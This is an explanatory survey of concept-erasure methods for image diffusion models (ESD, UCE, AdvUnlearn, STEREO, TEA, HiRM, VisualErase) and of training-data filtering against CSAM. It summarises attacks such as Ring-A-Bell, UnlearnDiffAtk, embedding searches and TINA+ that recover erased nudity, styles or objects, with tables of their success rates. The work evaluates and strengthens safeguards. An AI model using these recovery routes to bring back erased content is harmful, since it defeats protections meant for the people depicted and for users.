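The symbols z, c and ∅ mean the same as in the guidance formula, and c is now the embedding of "banana". ε_old is the frozen copy's noise prediction, ε_new is the prediction that the other copy learns to make, and η sets the strength of the erasure.

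The difference in brackets is what the word "banana" contributes to the prediction. ESD subtracts a multiple of this difference from the prediction without a prompt, whereas classifier-free guidance adds one. If the original network again predicts 0.3 without the prompt and 0.5 with it, the new target at η = 1 is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1.

The service then generates pictures with guidance as usual. If training has left the prediction without a prompt at 0.3, a guidance scale of 3 gives 0.3 + 3 × (0.1 − 0.3) = −0.3, compared with 0.9 from the original model, so the prompt "a banana" now steers the picture away from bananas.

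The target follows from a simple aim, which is to make a picture less likely the better it fits the word:

p_new(z) ∝ p_old(z) / p_old(c|z)^η

If one picture fits "banana" 100 times better than another, its probability relative to the other falls by a factor of 100 at η = 1 and 10,000 at η = 2. Taking the slopes of the logarithms and applying Bayes' rule turns this change in probability into the noise the model is trained to predict.

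Training takes 1,000 steps and no photographs, because the original model's ability to draw bananas supplies all the information needed to suppress them. The copy being trained produces half-finished pictures from the prompt "banana", the frozen copy makes its two predictions for each picture, and the copy being trained learns to match the target.

The developer also has to choose which weights to train. In Stable Diffusion, the prompt enters the denoising network through cross-attention layers, which connect words to regions of the picture. The other layers work on the picture itself. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u trains only the others. Gandikota and colleagues recommend ESD-x for narrow concepts, such as the style of a named artist, and ESD-u for nudity, which can appear even when the prompt doesn't mention it. In the same way, ESD-x suits a service that wants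 to stop requests for "a banana", and ESD-u suits one that also wants to keep bananas out of pictures of fruit bowls.

In a test with 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures, the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 796 images in which a detector found exposed body parts. ESD-u reduced this to 134, a drop of 83%. Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on filtered data, still produced 417. Raising η from 1 to 10 increased the drop to 92%, but it also cut a classifier's accuracy at recognising ordinary objects in the model's pictures by 34%, compared with 7% at η = 1.

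Objects were harder to erase cleanly. The team made ten models and erased a different kind of object from each. On average, a classifier recognised the erased object in 12.6% of pictures, down from 78.2%. Recognition of the other nine objects also fell, from 78.2% to 63.2%. After the team erased "church", the classifier still found a church in 54.2% of pictures. The model had often removed the crosses but left the building.

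### Unified Concept Editing

A second method needs no training. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, calculate new cross-attention weights directly, which takes less than a minute. Some later papers call the method Unified Concept Erasure, and both names shorten to UCE.

Each cross-attention layer multiplies a word's embedding by two tables of weights. One product, the key, determines which regions of the picture the word affects. The other, the value, determines what the word adds there. UCE changes both tables so that a forbidden word produces the key and value of a harmless one. For the banana service, "banana" could produce those of "fruit".

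Let W_old be one of the original tables and W its replacement. E is the set of concepts to erase, P is the set to preserve, and v* is the output that the developer wants for an erased concept, such as W_old multiplied by the embedding of "fruit". UCE chooses the W that minimises

Σ_{i in E} ‖W c_i − v_i*‖² + Σ_{j in P} ‖W c_j − W_old c_j‖²

The first sum is small when "banana" gives the output for "fruit". The second is small when preserved words, such as "lemon", give the same output as before. Because this is an ordinary least-squares problem, it has an exact solution:

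W = (Σ_E v_i* c_iᵀ + Σ_P W_old c_j c_jᵀ) (Σ_E c_i c_iᵀ + Σ_P c_j c_jᵀ)⁻¹

To see what the edit does, suppose an embedding has only two numbers and a single output controls how strongly the picture shows a curved yellow fruit. The old weights are (8, 6). The word "banana" has the embedding (1, 0), so its output is 8. The service wants to lower this to 2, the output for "fruit". It also wants to keep "yellow crescent", which has the embedding (0, 1), at 6 so that users can still ask for moons. The weights (2, 6) achieve both exactly.

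A roundabout description of a banana might have the embedding (0.3, 0.9). Its output was 0.3 × 8 + 0.9 × 6 = 7.8 before the edit and is 0.3 × 2 + 0.9 × 6 = 6 after it. The edit removes three quarters of the word's effect but less than a quarter of the description's. Real embeddings have far more numbers, so the loss for a given description has to be measured.

On plain requests for named objects, UCE did better than ESD-u. After UCE's edit, a classifier recognised the erased object in 2.6% of pictures and the other objects in 79.8%, the latter slightly more often than before the edit. UCE did worse on nudity, which it cut by 49%, while ESD-u cut it by 64% in the same paper. This fits UCE's design, since it edits only the layers through which the prompt's words affect the picture, and many prompts that lead to nudity don't name it.

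The least-squares compromise also gets harder as the list grows. A standard score for how well pictures match their prompts fell only from 31.3 to 30.1 with 100 artists erased, but with 500 it fell to 21.1 and the pictures were much poorer. UCE remains in use partly because it works on any model with this kind of cross-attention and needs no retraining, which is why *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) includes it as a baseline.

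### Requests that do not name the concept

The object tests above used simple prompts such as "an image of a church". *EMMA* (2025), a benchmark for concept erasure, also includes prompts that refer to the erased concept only indirectly. Models edited with the five methods it tested often drew the concept anyway, and they also failed to draw permitted things that looked similar. The banana service's edited model might therefore fail to draw a plantain but still draw a banana when someone describes one without naming it.

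*AEGIS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain the first failure. The researchers used ESD to erase one word for nudity, then measured how much the model's noise predictions changed for that word and four related ones. The predictions changed a lot for the erased word and its closest synonym, but much less for the other three. The erasure had mainly affected a small group of words, while others with overlapping meanings kept much of their effect.

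*Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) reports that an erased model can also pass a test with one starting noise and draw the forbidden concept from another, with no change to the prompt. A short training run covers only a small part of the possible starting noises. A developer who tests each prompt once, always with the same noise, may therefore greatly underestimate how often the concept returns.

### Three tests of robustness

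Researchers also test erased models against people who try to bring the concept back. Three tests have become common, and they differ in the tester's access to the model. A black-box tester can't look inside the model, while a white-box tester has all its files.

| Test | What it measures | Access it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell | Whether specially prepared text prompts bring the concept back | Black-box |
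| UnlearnDiffAtk | Whether text prompts tuned to this particular model bring it back | White-box |
| Circumventing Concept Erasure | Whether any embedding brings it back, even one that no ordinary text would produce | White-box |

Minh Pham and colleagues introduced the last of these in 2023. It is the most demanding because it bypasses language. An embedding can be any list of numbers, so it isn't limited to existing words and parts of words as a text prompt is. The test therefore measures what the denoising network can still generate, even if a user couldn't ask for it in words.

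Saha, Anguluri and Gaur (2026), in *To Erase, or Not to Erase*, ran these tests on edited versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used Ring-A-Bell only to test for nudity, its main purpose. The table gives the percentage of attempts that produced the erased concept.

| Concept and model | Plain request | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiffAtk | Embedding test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, unedited | 65.2 | 89.9 | 82.2 | 84.9 |
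| Nudity, ESD | 4.2 | 36.5 | 44.2 | 86.1 |
| Nudity, UCE | 23.4 | 34.2 | 70.9 | 71.2 |
| Van Gogh's style, unedited | 76.0 | not run | 83.0 | 65.5 |
| Van Gogh's style, ESD | 2.2 | not run | 35.9 | 27.2 |
| Van Gogh's style, UCE | 65.0 | not run | 89.9 | 76.6 |
| Garbage truck, unedited | 96.2 | not run | 92.0 | 97.1 |
| Garbage truck, ESD | 3.2 | not run | 40.0 | 93.8 |
| Garbage truck, UCE | 0.0 | not run | 16.8 | 92.1 |

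The problem is clearest with garbage trucks. After the UCE edit, plain requests never produced one, but prompts tuned to the model did so 17% of the time. With a suitable embedding, the rate was 92%, nearly as high as for the unedited model. The network could still draw garbage trucks, even though asking for one in plain words no longer worked. Similarly, ESD reduced the rate of nudity for plain requests from 65% to 4% but gave no protection in the embedding test.

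UCE's results for Van Gogh are less informative about recovery because, in this set-up, the erasure had mostly failed before any attack. Plain requests still produced the style 65% of the time.

Rates from different papers are hard to compare. For UnlearnDiffAtk attacks on ESD's erasure of nudity, Saha and colleagues measured a 44% success rate, *AEGIS* measured 76%, and Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026), in *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, measured 92%. On the embedding test, however, Chatthee and colleagues found a lower rate for ESD than the one in the table, 69% compared with 86%. The papers probably differ in their starting prompts, how long they ran the test and what they counted as nudity. All of them found that the early methods are far weaker under attack than results from plain requests suggest.

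The Ring-A-Bell column is the most relevant to a closed service, where users can type text but normally can't inspect the model or supply an embedding. Its rates of about 35% are still high, because a user with a supply of such prompts would have a 95% chance of at least one success in seven attempts, if the attempts were independent. The service's other safeguards would have to stop most of those attempts.

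Some services also accept pictures as input, for editing or to personalise the results, which gives an erased concept another way to return. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) tested erased models with text, learned embeddings and starting noise derived from existing pictures. The erasure methods worked well against text, but with the other two kinds of input the concept came back more than 90% of the time when the tester had full access to the model.

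### Hiding a concept and removing it

Early erasure methods are commonly thought to hide a concept without removing it. They break the link between certain words and the concept but leave most of what the network uses to draw it. ESD-x and UCE change only the cross-attention layers, and Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues had themselves noted that other layers help to draw a car whether or not the prompt contains the word "car". So "banana" can come to mean "fruit" while the layers that draw a banana's peel and curve stay unchanged. ESD-u changes those other layers, but trains them with only the concept's name as the prompt.

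In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) set out to test this distinction. In what they call guidance-based avoidance, the model steers away from a concept when the prompt names it but can still draw it under other conditions. In destruction-based removal, the model is unlikely to draw the concept however the process begins. The prompt may still guide it toward a banana, but the closest thing it can draw might be a lemon.

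They tried to erase ten kinds of object and three art styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, using seven methods. The methods included UCE, the two versions of ESD, and two blunter ones, gradient ascent and Task Vector. Gradient ascent trains the model to get worse at drawing the concept. Task Vector first trains a copy to draw the concept more readily, then moves the original model's weights in the opposite direction.

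The study used four kinds of probe:

- searching for a text or embedding that brings the concept back;
- giving the model part of a picture, or an unfinished one, to complete;
- adding extra random noise while the model draws;
- tracking what the model draws in place of the concept as the erasure gets stronger.

The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept, in percent. The last row shows how often it recognised unrelated concepts that the model was supposed to keep.

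| Probe | UCE | ESD-x | ESD-u | Task Vector | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 4.4 | 3.6 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| Embedding search | 71.2 | 65.9 | 31.8 | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 26.8 | 21.0 | 16.6 | 10.3 | 6.5 |
| Unfinished picture | 42.7 | 37.8 | 32.5 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Extra noise | 21.9 | 30.7 | 27.7 | 11.0 | 2.7 |
| Unrelated concepts | 75.0 | 71.3 | 70.4 | 60.4 | 52.2 |

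All five methods look almost equally good on plain requests, but they differ on the other probes. UCE and ESD-x, which edit only the cross-attention layers, did worst in the embedding search, and ESD-u did about twice as well. Gradient ascent resisted nearly everything.

For the unfinished pictures, the original model did the first 5 of 50 denoising steps and the edited model did the rest. The model edited with UCE produced the concept 43% of the time, compared with only 1% for the model edited with gradient ascent, because UCE had left much more of the concept in place. Both received the same kind of unfinished pictures, so the original model's steps alone don't explain why the concept returned. Gradient ascent had also damaged the model's drawing in general, but hardly enough to explain such a large difference.

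The extra-noise results are harder to interpret because Lu and colleagues ran this probe several times and kept the picture that best matched the concept. They also compared two standard methods of generating pictures. The edited models almost never produced the concept with the method that adds no randomness after the start. When a normal amount of randomness was added at every step, ESD-u produced the concept 13% of the time, UCE 17% and ESD-x 20%. A user could therefore encounter an erased concept just by using a different standard setting.

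The images that the models produced in place of the erased concept also fit the distinction. As the erasure got stronger, models edited with gradient ascent or Task Vector tended to settle on one consistent substitute, as expected if the prompt still pushed them toward the missing concept. The ESD models produced varied images, more like a model given no prompt. Lu and colleagues treat this only as supporting evidence, since a model that merely avoids a concept could also settle on a consistent substitute.

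The two categories are not entirely distinct. Task Vector did well in the embedding search, but it still filled in a recognisable *Starry Night* when given a partly covered copy of Van Gogh's painting. In some cases, extra noise brought back a church after both searches had failed. A developer who runs only one of these tests can easily conclude that a concept is gone when another test would recover it.

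More thorough removal also did more damage to other concepts. The classifier recognised unrelated concepts in 75% of UCE's pictures but only 52% of those made after gradient ascent. Some of this damage may be unavoidable, because related concepts share features. A model with no trace of bananas might also have trouble with plantains and crescent moons. Lu and colleagues point out that it is often unclear what an ideal erasure should do in such cases.

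The same trade-off appears in FLUX, a newer open-weight model. Chatthee and colleagues erased a politician, a painter's style and a cartoon character from it. ESD removed the concepts completely but severely changed other pictures, while UCE did much less damage but left the concepts recognisable in 33% of pictures.

### Whether the tests themselves supply the concept

A sceptic could say that some of these tests don't prove the erased concept is still in the model. An embedding contains many numbers, and a long enough search might find a set that makes a network generate a banana even if it has never learned about bananas. The concept would then have come from the search.

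If an embedding search could put any concept into any model, it should also have worked on models edited with gradient ascent, but it succeeded only 0.6% of the time. This evidence is partial, because gradient ascent may also have made the network respond poorly to embeddings in general. A model trained from the start without the concept would be a better comparison.

In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026), Shi, Wei and colleagues took a small part of the original model's internal response to a concept and added it to the edited model while it was generating an image, without changing the prompt or the weights. As a control, they added random signals of the same size. Cats returned in 74% of pictures after ESD-x and 76% after UCE, but only 10% after ESD-u. Nudity returned in 71%, 59% and 48%, respectively. The random signals never brought back cats, and brought back nudity in at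 most 6% of pictures.

These rates somewhat overstate the test's success. Shi and colleagues ran two variants for each case, and these rates come from the more successful one. Some of the pictures that the detector counted contained only cat-like textures or parts. The team also acknowledges that the added signal carries information from the original model, so the edited model may have built the concept partly from that signal.

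Other concepts hardly returned. Monet's style never did, and Pikachu appeared in at most 9% of pictures after ESD or UCE. This could mean that erasure removed these concepts more thoroughly, or that the signal was the wrong one. The evidence that erasure leaves visual knowledge intact is good for common objects and nudity, but much weaker for most of the art styles and characters in this study.

### What this means for open-weight models

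Further training can also restore an erased concept, as *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (2025) demonstrated for several leading erasure methods. Erasure tends to leave much of the underlying ability in the network, so the training only has to reconnect it.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do this, and has the full access that the white-box tests assume. If the unedited version is already public, as with Stable Diffusion 1.4, a determined user can use the older files instead of recovering the concept. Erasure therefore offers little protection against determined users, despite the original claim that it made a model's weights safe to distribute.

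The edit is still useful for everyone else who downloads the model. The drop from 796 nude images to 134 came from prompts that often didn't ask for nudity, so people who use the edited model without changing it will see far fewer unwanted pictures.

Erasure can be more effective in a closed service, where users normally can't retrain the model or supply an embedding. Later methods, such as AdvUnlearn and STEREO, are designed to make erased concepts harder to recover by including recovery attempts in training.

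## Concept erasure trained to resist recovery

A developer can run recovery tests while erasing a concept. For example, after erasing bananas, the developer looks for an input that still makes the model draw one, trains the model not to draw a banana in response, and repeats the search. This is a form of adversarial training, which engineers also use to make image classifiers harder to fool. It has made erasure much more robust to reworded prompts, but it mostly protects against the kinds of input that the developer searched, and it often makes the model worse at drawing permitted things.

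### AdvUnlearn, RECE and STEREO

Many erasure methods minimise a sum of two errors:

‖ε_new(z, c) − ε_target‖² + λ · ‖ε_new(z, r) − ε_old(z, r)‖²

The first error is small when the edited model's noise prediction for the forbidden concept c matches a chosen target, such as the one Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) computes. The second is small when the predictions for a permitted concept r, such as "lemon", stay the same. λ weights the second error.

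AdvUnlearn, which Yimeng Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaces c with a prompt that still makes the model produce the concept, as Li and colleagues explain in their AEGIS paper. If the word "banana" no longer produces the fruit but a description of it does, the next round of training suppresses the description. AdvUnlearn usually retrains the text encoder and leaves the denoising network unchanged.

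RECE, also from 2024, builds on Unified Concept Editing (UCE) and changes the same cross-attention weights. After the first edit, it calculates an embedding that still produces the concept, removes that embedding with another exact edit, and repeats both steps.

STEREO, from the same year, changes the denoising network. It alternates between searching for embeddings that restore the concept and erasing the concept again, then ends by training the network against the embeddings it found. In *VisualErase*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran STEREO with 6,000 updates for the search and only 600 for the erasure.

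Xiang and colleagues also compared these methods on Van Gogh's style. The table gives the percentage of attempts that recovered the style. TINA+ tests whether the network can still draw the concept using only visual information and no text.

| Model | UnlearnDiffAtk | Embedding test | TINA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 96 | 60 | 76 |
| ESD | 32 | 8 | 60 |
| RECE | 64 | 40 | 72 |
| AdvUnlearn | 2 | 44 | 68 |
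| STEREO | 0 | 4 | 46 |

AdvUnlearn was trained against text prompts and resists them almost completely, but it does worse than plain ESD on the embedding test. STEREO was trained against embeddings and resists both text and embeddings. Neither method was trained against text-free recovery, and both remain vulnerable to it.

### AEGIS

Training against more inputs helps less if the model is learning to steer away from the wrong embedding. Li and colleagues found that erasing a single word can leave related words with much of their effect. AEGIS therefore steers the model away from an embedding near the centre of the whole concept, and recalculates that embedding during training. For the banana service, this embedding would represent what "banana", its synonyms and its descriptions have in common. AEGIS also penalises large changes to the weights, so it doesn't need a separate set of permitted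 concepts to train on.

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, UnlearnDiffAtk recovered nudity in 8.5% of attempts and Ring-A-Bell in 3.5%, compared with 14.1% and 7.0% against STEREO. Most of the improvement came from the new target, since the UnlearnDiffAtk rate rose to 52.1% when Li and colleagues left it out.

### TEA

*TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) retrained only the text encoder. A language model wrote 50 prompts containing the forbidden concept and five harmless counterparts for each. For the banana service, "a monkey eats a banana" might be paired with "a monkey eats a mango". A small network called a discriminator predicts from the embeddings which prompts contained the concept. The encoder learns to make the two groups indistinguishable while keeping the harmless embeddings close to their original values.

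The denoising network receives only the embeddings, so it can't treat the two groups differently if nothing in the embeddings separates them. Farashah and colleagues express this as a bound:

R(forbidden) ≤ R(harmless) + ½ d

R is the probability that a prompt from a group produces the concept. d is twice the largest difference between the shares of the two groups that any classifier from a suitable family flags. If the best classifier flags 60% of the banana prompts and 50% of the mango prompts, the difference is 0.1 and d is 0.2. Bananas can then appear at most 10 percentage points more often for the banana prompts than for the mango prompts. The bound applies only to prompts like those in the two groups, so unusual hostile prompts need separate tests.

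TEA cut the average attack success rate on Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 92.6% to 1.1% across three collections of hostile prompts, Ring-A-Bell, MMA and P4D. AdvUnlearn reached 1.4%, but its training took about 15 hours, compared with about five seconds for TEA. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, a newer model with a different kind of denoising network, TEA cut the rate from 42.8% to 7.5%, while the two other defences tested cut it to about 25%.

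### HiRM

*Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (Lee, Kim and Hwang, 2026) also edits the text encoder. Its method, HiRM, changes only the encoder's first block of layers. To erase "banana", it trains that block until the encoder's final output for the word is a random direction or represents a broader concept, such as "fruit". Early layers hold features that many concepts share, and an earlier version that trained the first block on its own output badly damaged other pictures.

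For nudity, Ring-A-Bell succeeded against HiRM at most 2.1% of the time, and UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 19% to 23% of the time. Lee and colleagues also ran the tests from Lu and colleagues that use unfinished pictures and extra noise. The table shows how often, in percent, a classifier recognised both the erased objects and styles and unrelated ones.

| Method | Unfinished picture | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
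|---|---|---|---|
| HiRM | 9.4 | 7.0 | 81.1 |
| UCE | 42.7 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| RECE | 36.5 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| STEREO | 3.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.1 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

Lee and colleagues report recovery rates of 21% to 37% for the two versions of ESD. They ran only HiRM themselves and took the other methods' results from Lu and colleagues, so small differences between HiRM and the others may come from the set-up, but large ones are still informative. STEREO and gradient ascent resist recovery better than HiRM, but only about 52% of their pictures of unrelated concepts are recognisable, compared with 81% for HiRM.

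These two tests get around the wording of a prompt, but they still use one. When HiRM's model completes an unfinished image of a banana, its encoder turns the word "banana" into something else, so the remaining steps no longer steer toward the fruit. HiRM doesn't change the denoising network, which can probably still draw bananas. A text-free test such as TINA+ would therefore probably recover the concept more often.

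### VisualErase

VisualErase trains the denoising network on pairs of pictures, each made up of a picture that contains the concept and an edited copy that doesn't but is otherwise as similar as possible. The banana service could use a photograph of a monkey eating a banana and a copy in which the monkey eats a mango. The network learns to turn a noisy version of the first picture into the second.

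Training mixes the compressed banana picture z_banana with noise ε to get the noisy picture z = α · z_banana + σ · ε, where α and σ set the amounts of each. Ordinary training teaches the network to predict ε. VisualErase teaches it to predict

(z − α · z_mango) / σ

Suppose one number in the compressed picture is 1 in the banana version and 0.25 in the mango version. With α = 0.8, σ = 0.6 and noise of 0.5, the noisy value is 1.1. A prediction of 0.5 would lead back to the banana. VisualErase instead trains the network to predict (1.1 − 0.8 × 0.25) / 0.6 = 1.5, which leads to the mango.

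The network learns this both with the picture's caption and with a blank prompt. When it was trained with captions alone, TINA+ still recovered Van Gogh's style 66% of the time, but adding the blank prompt reduced this to 0%. The style was never recovered from the full method in any of the seven tests Xiang and colleagues ran for it. TINA+ recovered a celebrity's face in 6% of cases after erasure with this method, compared with 94% after erasure with STEREO.

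Xiang and several of the same colleagues also developed TINA+, so they knew which weakness their defence had to fix. The style results appear to rest on only 50 cases per test. If 50 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 5.8% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, a user who could repeat the test would probably succeed within about 50 attempts.

### What robustness costs an ordinary user

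A user who asks for a picture of a lemon doesn't benefit from a model's resistance to hostile embeddings, and may get a worse picture because of it. STEREO leaves 53% of unrelated pictures recognisable, so a user who redraws until the picture is right needs 1.9 tries on average, compared with 1.2 for HiRM, which leaves 81% recognisable. The extra tries affect every user, while only a few would ever try to recover the forbidden concept.

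The damage is often worst for concepts close to the erased one. Saha and colleagues give the example of erasing "garbage truck" and losing "tow truck". When Farashah and colleagues used TEA to erase ten celebrities, a detector's accuracy at recognising 100 others fell from 89.8% to 82.6%. A measure averaged over ordinary captions can miss such losses. When STEREO erased Van Gogh's style, the model's FID (lower is better) rose only from 14.0 to 15.8, yet STEREO did very badly on unrelated concepts in the other test, though that test erased different things.

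TEA does reduce the unwanted nudity that ordinary users see. A detector found eight exposed body parts in images that a TEA-edited model made from 4,703 real users' prompts, over 99% fewer than with the unedited model.

Saha and colleagues criticise the usual practice of reporting robustness and picture quality separately, and propose a combined score. They convert the attack success rate A (as a fraction) and the FID into values between 0 and 1 and take the harmonic mean:

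a = 1 − A, f = 1 / (1 + log(1 + FID)), score = 2af / (a + f)

The harmonic mean is low if either value is low, so perfect robustness can't make up for useless pictures. But the formula also reflects a judgement about how much each matters. With natural logarithms, a model with an FID of 15 that fails against 30% of attacks scores 0.38, while one with an FID of 30 that never fails scores 0.37. A provider worried about sexual images of real people might well prefer the second.

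### Newer models and longer lists of concepts

Most of the evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model, and results on other models are usually weaker. UnlearnDiffAtk recovered nudity from AEGIS in 8.5% of attempts on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 26.8% on Stable Diffusion 2.1. Li and colleagues suspect that the newer model's text encoder and training data left its concepts more entangled.

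On FLUX, Ring-A-Bell succeeded 38% to 44% of the time against HiRM, compared with about 87% to 88% against the unedited model. TEA's average on FLUX was 24.5%, down from 66.2%. HiRM and TEA were both at a disadvantage because their developers had trained the encoders for other models and simply moved them to FLUX. These results don't show how well erasure would work in a chat model that generates images itself.

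The tests also cover few concepts, most often nudity, Van Gogh's style and simple objects such as churches. A real service might need to block thousands of people and characters. When Lee and colleagues combined separate HiRM edits for six styles, a classifier recognised the remaining styles in only 66% of pictures, compared with about 90% after a single edit. They merged the edits by simple averaging, so a better method might do less damage.

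A low recovery rate can also come from bad pictures, because a detector can't recognise a celebrity in a picture without a face. Farashah and colleagues found a face in only 71% of AdvUnlearn's pictures after erasing one celebrity. For TEA, the share was always at least 96.8%.

### The same method in different papers

The same method can look strong in one paper and weak in another. The table gives the percentage of UnlearnDiffAtk attempts that recovered nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Xiang and colleagues scored their pictures with both the automatic detector NudeNet and a stricter judge of their own.

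| Method | Li and colleagues | Lee and colleagues | Xiang and colleagues, NudeNet | Xiang and colleagues, stricter judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 73 to 76 | 74.7 | 76.1 | 5.6 |
| RECE | 72.5 | 21.8 | 63.4 | 2.1 |
| AdvUnlearn | 64.8 | not tested | 23.2 | 0.7 |
| STEREO | 14.1 | not tested | 25.4 | 0.0 |

The results for AdvUnlearn differ partly because Li and colleagues applied every method to the denoising network to make the comparison even, whereas AdvUnlearn normally retrains the text encoder. Their 64.8% is therefore weak evidence of how AdvUnlearn performs when used as its developers intended. Lee and colleagues gave each method a list of nine terms to erase, which may explain why RECE did so much better in their test.

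The choice of judge matters even more. Xiang and colleagues found that NudeNet often flagged blurred pictures, male torsos and even suits of armour. Their own judge combines NudeNet with LlavaGuard, a model that assesses whether images are safe, and counts a picture as explicit only if explicit anatomy is recognisable. On 83 labelled pictures, it wrongly flagged none but missed four of the 19 explicit ones. They chose its thresholds using those same pictures, so it may do worse on others.

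UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against VisualErase 30.5% of the time by NudeNet's count, more often than against AdvUnlearn or STEREO, but never by the stricter count. The TINA+ result depends less on the judge. TINA+ succeeded 19.5% of the time against VisualErase by NudeNet's count and over 90% of the time against each of the others, so VisualErase's advantage on that test seems real even if its perfect score depends on the counting method.

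Farashah and colleagues had the same problem with FLUX. NudeNet counted 48.1% of the Ring-A-Bell pictures as successful attacks on TEA, but many of these showed clothed people with bare shoulders or midriffs. LlavaGuard rated 16.5% of the same pictures as unsafe.

### Erasure in closed services and open-weight models

For a closed service, the low rates against prepared text matter most. Erasure also combines well with other safeguards. If hostile prompts succeed 7.5% of the time, as they do against TEA on Stable Diffusion 3.5, a user has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 39 attempts. If an output classifier then misses one forbidden picture in twenty, the user needs about 800 attempts for the same chance, assuming the two safeguards fail independently, and a provider has a good chance of noticing that many.

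Two erasures in different parts of a model can also reinforce each other. ESD reduced the success rate of one version of the Ring-A-Bell attack on FLUX from 88.4% to 41.1%, and HiRM alone reduced it to 37.9%. With both, Lee and colleagues measured 12.6%, below the 17.6% expected if the two failed independently, and pictures matched ordinary prompts almost as well as before. But adding HiRM to another erasure method raised the success rate of the MMA attack from 3.2% to 4.4%, so a provider has to test each combination.

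Permanent edits also don't slow image generation. Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Acupuncturist*, found that three defences that instead intervene each time the model generates an image made generation 14% to 126% slower. But a permanent edit affects every user equally, so making an exception for a medical illustrator, for example, is harder than with a filter.

The case for erasure as the only protection for an open-weight model is much weaker. Xiahou and colleagues consider public release as well as controlled services, but hold that the developer is not responsible for what happens after someone changes the weights. Farashah and colleagues exclude such changes from their tests and call resistance to further training an open problem. Lee and colleagues say they intend HiRM for services that a provider or platform controls.

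TEA and HiRM have a further weakness when anyone can download the model, because they change only the text encoder. The developers could add their encoders to FLUX without retraining it, and a user could just as easily replace them. VisualErase changes the denoising network itself and is therefore more promising for open release. However, its seven tests only search for inputs that bring back the erased concept. They don't alter the weights, so they don't show whether the erasure would survive further training.

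## An experiment in removing a concept from the training data

Training-data filtering, unlike concept erasure, tries to keep a generator from learning a concept at all. If the banana service had trained its model without any pictures of bananas, the model would have much less knowledge of them for an unusual prompt to recover.

*Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), by the child-safety organisation Thorn, advises developers of open-source models to keep images of children out of datasets that contain adult sexual content, because a model might combine the two even if it has never seen any CSAM. It rates the measure's expected impact as "significant", the higher of its two grades. Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Stability AI were among the companies that joined the initiative (Polgar, *All Tech Is Human Partners with Thorn and Leading Tech Companies*, 2024). A year and a half later,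 Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) called for more companies to address the risk of such combinations.

### How models combine what they learned separately

*Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) studied this ability with simple shapes. Each shape was a circle or a triangle, red or blue, and large or small, which gives eight combinations. A small diffusion model trained on only some of these could learn to draw the others.

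The ability to combine concepts appeared suddenly during training. The team scored each picture by multiplying the probabilities that its shape, colour and size were right. The score is 0.22 when each probability is 0.6, and 0.86 when each is 0.95. A model can therefore seem unable to combine concepts until it has learned all of them well. The model needed considerably more training to combine concepts that were rare in its training data, which suggests that even an imperfect filter could help.

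Okawa and colleagues warn against applying their results directly to large models. They found that Stable Diffusion 2.1 could draw lizards in unusual colours, but when asked for an oddly coloured panda, it changed the background or lighting instead. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) links success at combining concepts in new ways partly to how completely the training descriptions cover the concepts in each picture. *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) reports that diffusion models get worse at new combinations as more combinations are missing from their training data. Thorn's advice addresses a real risk, but a developer can't easily predict which concepts a model will manage to combine.

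### Finding the pictures to remove

CSAM combines two concepts, a person under 18 and sexually explicit conduct. Removing either from the training data should make the combination harder to generate. Creţu and colleagues removed the concept of children because it is easier to define. Their definition includes drawings and statues of children, as well as pictures that show only part of a child's body.

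The researchers tested more than 20 automatic detectors on pictures that people had labelled. The best one used both a model that answers questions about pictures and a search for child-related words in the captions. It found 93.9% of the pictures of children but also wrongly flagged 35% of the other pictures. Without the word search, it found 89.8% and wrongly flagged 13%. The search also matched letters inside longer words, so it flagged any caption containing "celebration" because that word contains "brat".

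The team applied this detector to two sets of captioned web pictures. CC3M has 2.3 million pictures of all kinds, and LAION-Face has 34.3 million, each with at least one human face. On LAION-Face the detector found only 87.3% of the pictures of children. A better combination found 92.4%, but running it on the whole set would have cost about $23,400 and taken an estimated 11,920 days.

About 7% of the pictures in CC3M show children, but the filter removed 27% of the set, so roughly three quarters of the deleted pictures contained no child.

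### The security game

Creţu and colleagues define protection through a game between an attacker and the model's developer. An attacker with enough access to the model may first alter it. The attacker then chooses a prompt, the model generates an image, and the attacker wins if a judge decides that the image has all the properties the attacker wanted.

Nobody can test every possible prompt, so the developer instead asks how long a given attacker would need. The model is secure enough against that attacker if

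t₁ + t₂ · Q ≥ t_max

Here t₁ is the time needed to alter the model, t₂ is the time needed to draw and check one picture, and Q is the number of tries that gives a 95% chance of success. The developer chooses t_max, for example 20 years. With that value, if the attacker leaves the model unaltered and each try takes ten seconds, Q must be at least about 63 million, so at most about one try in 21 million can succeed.

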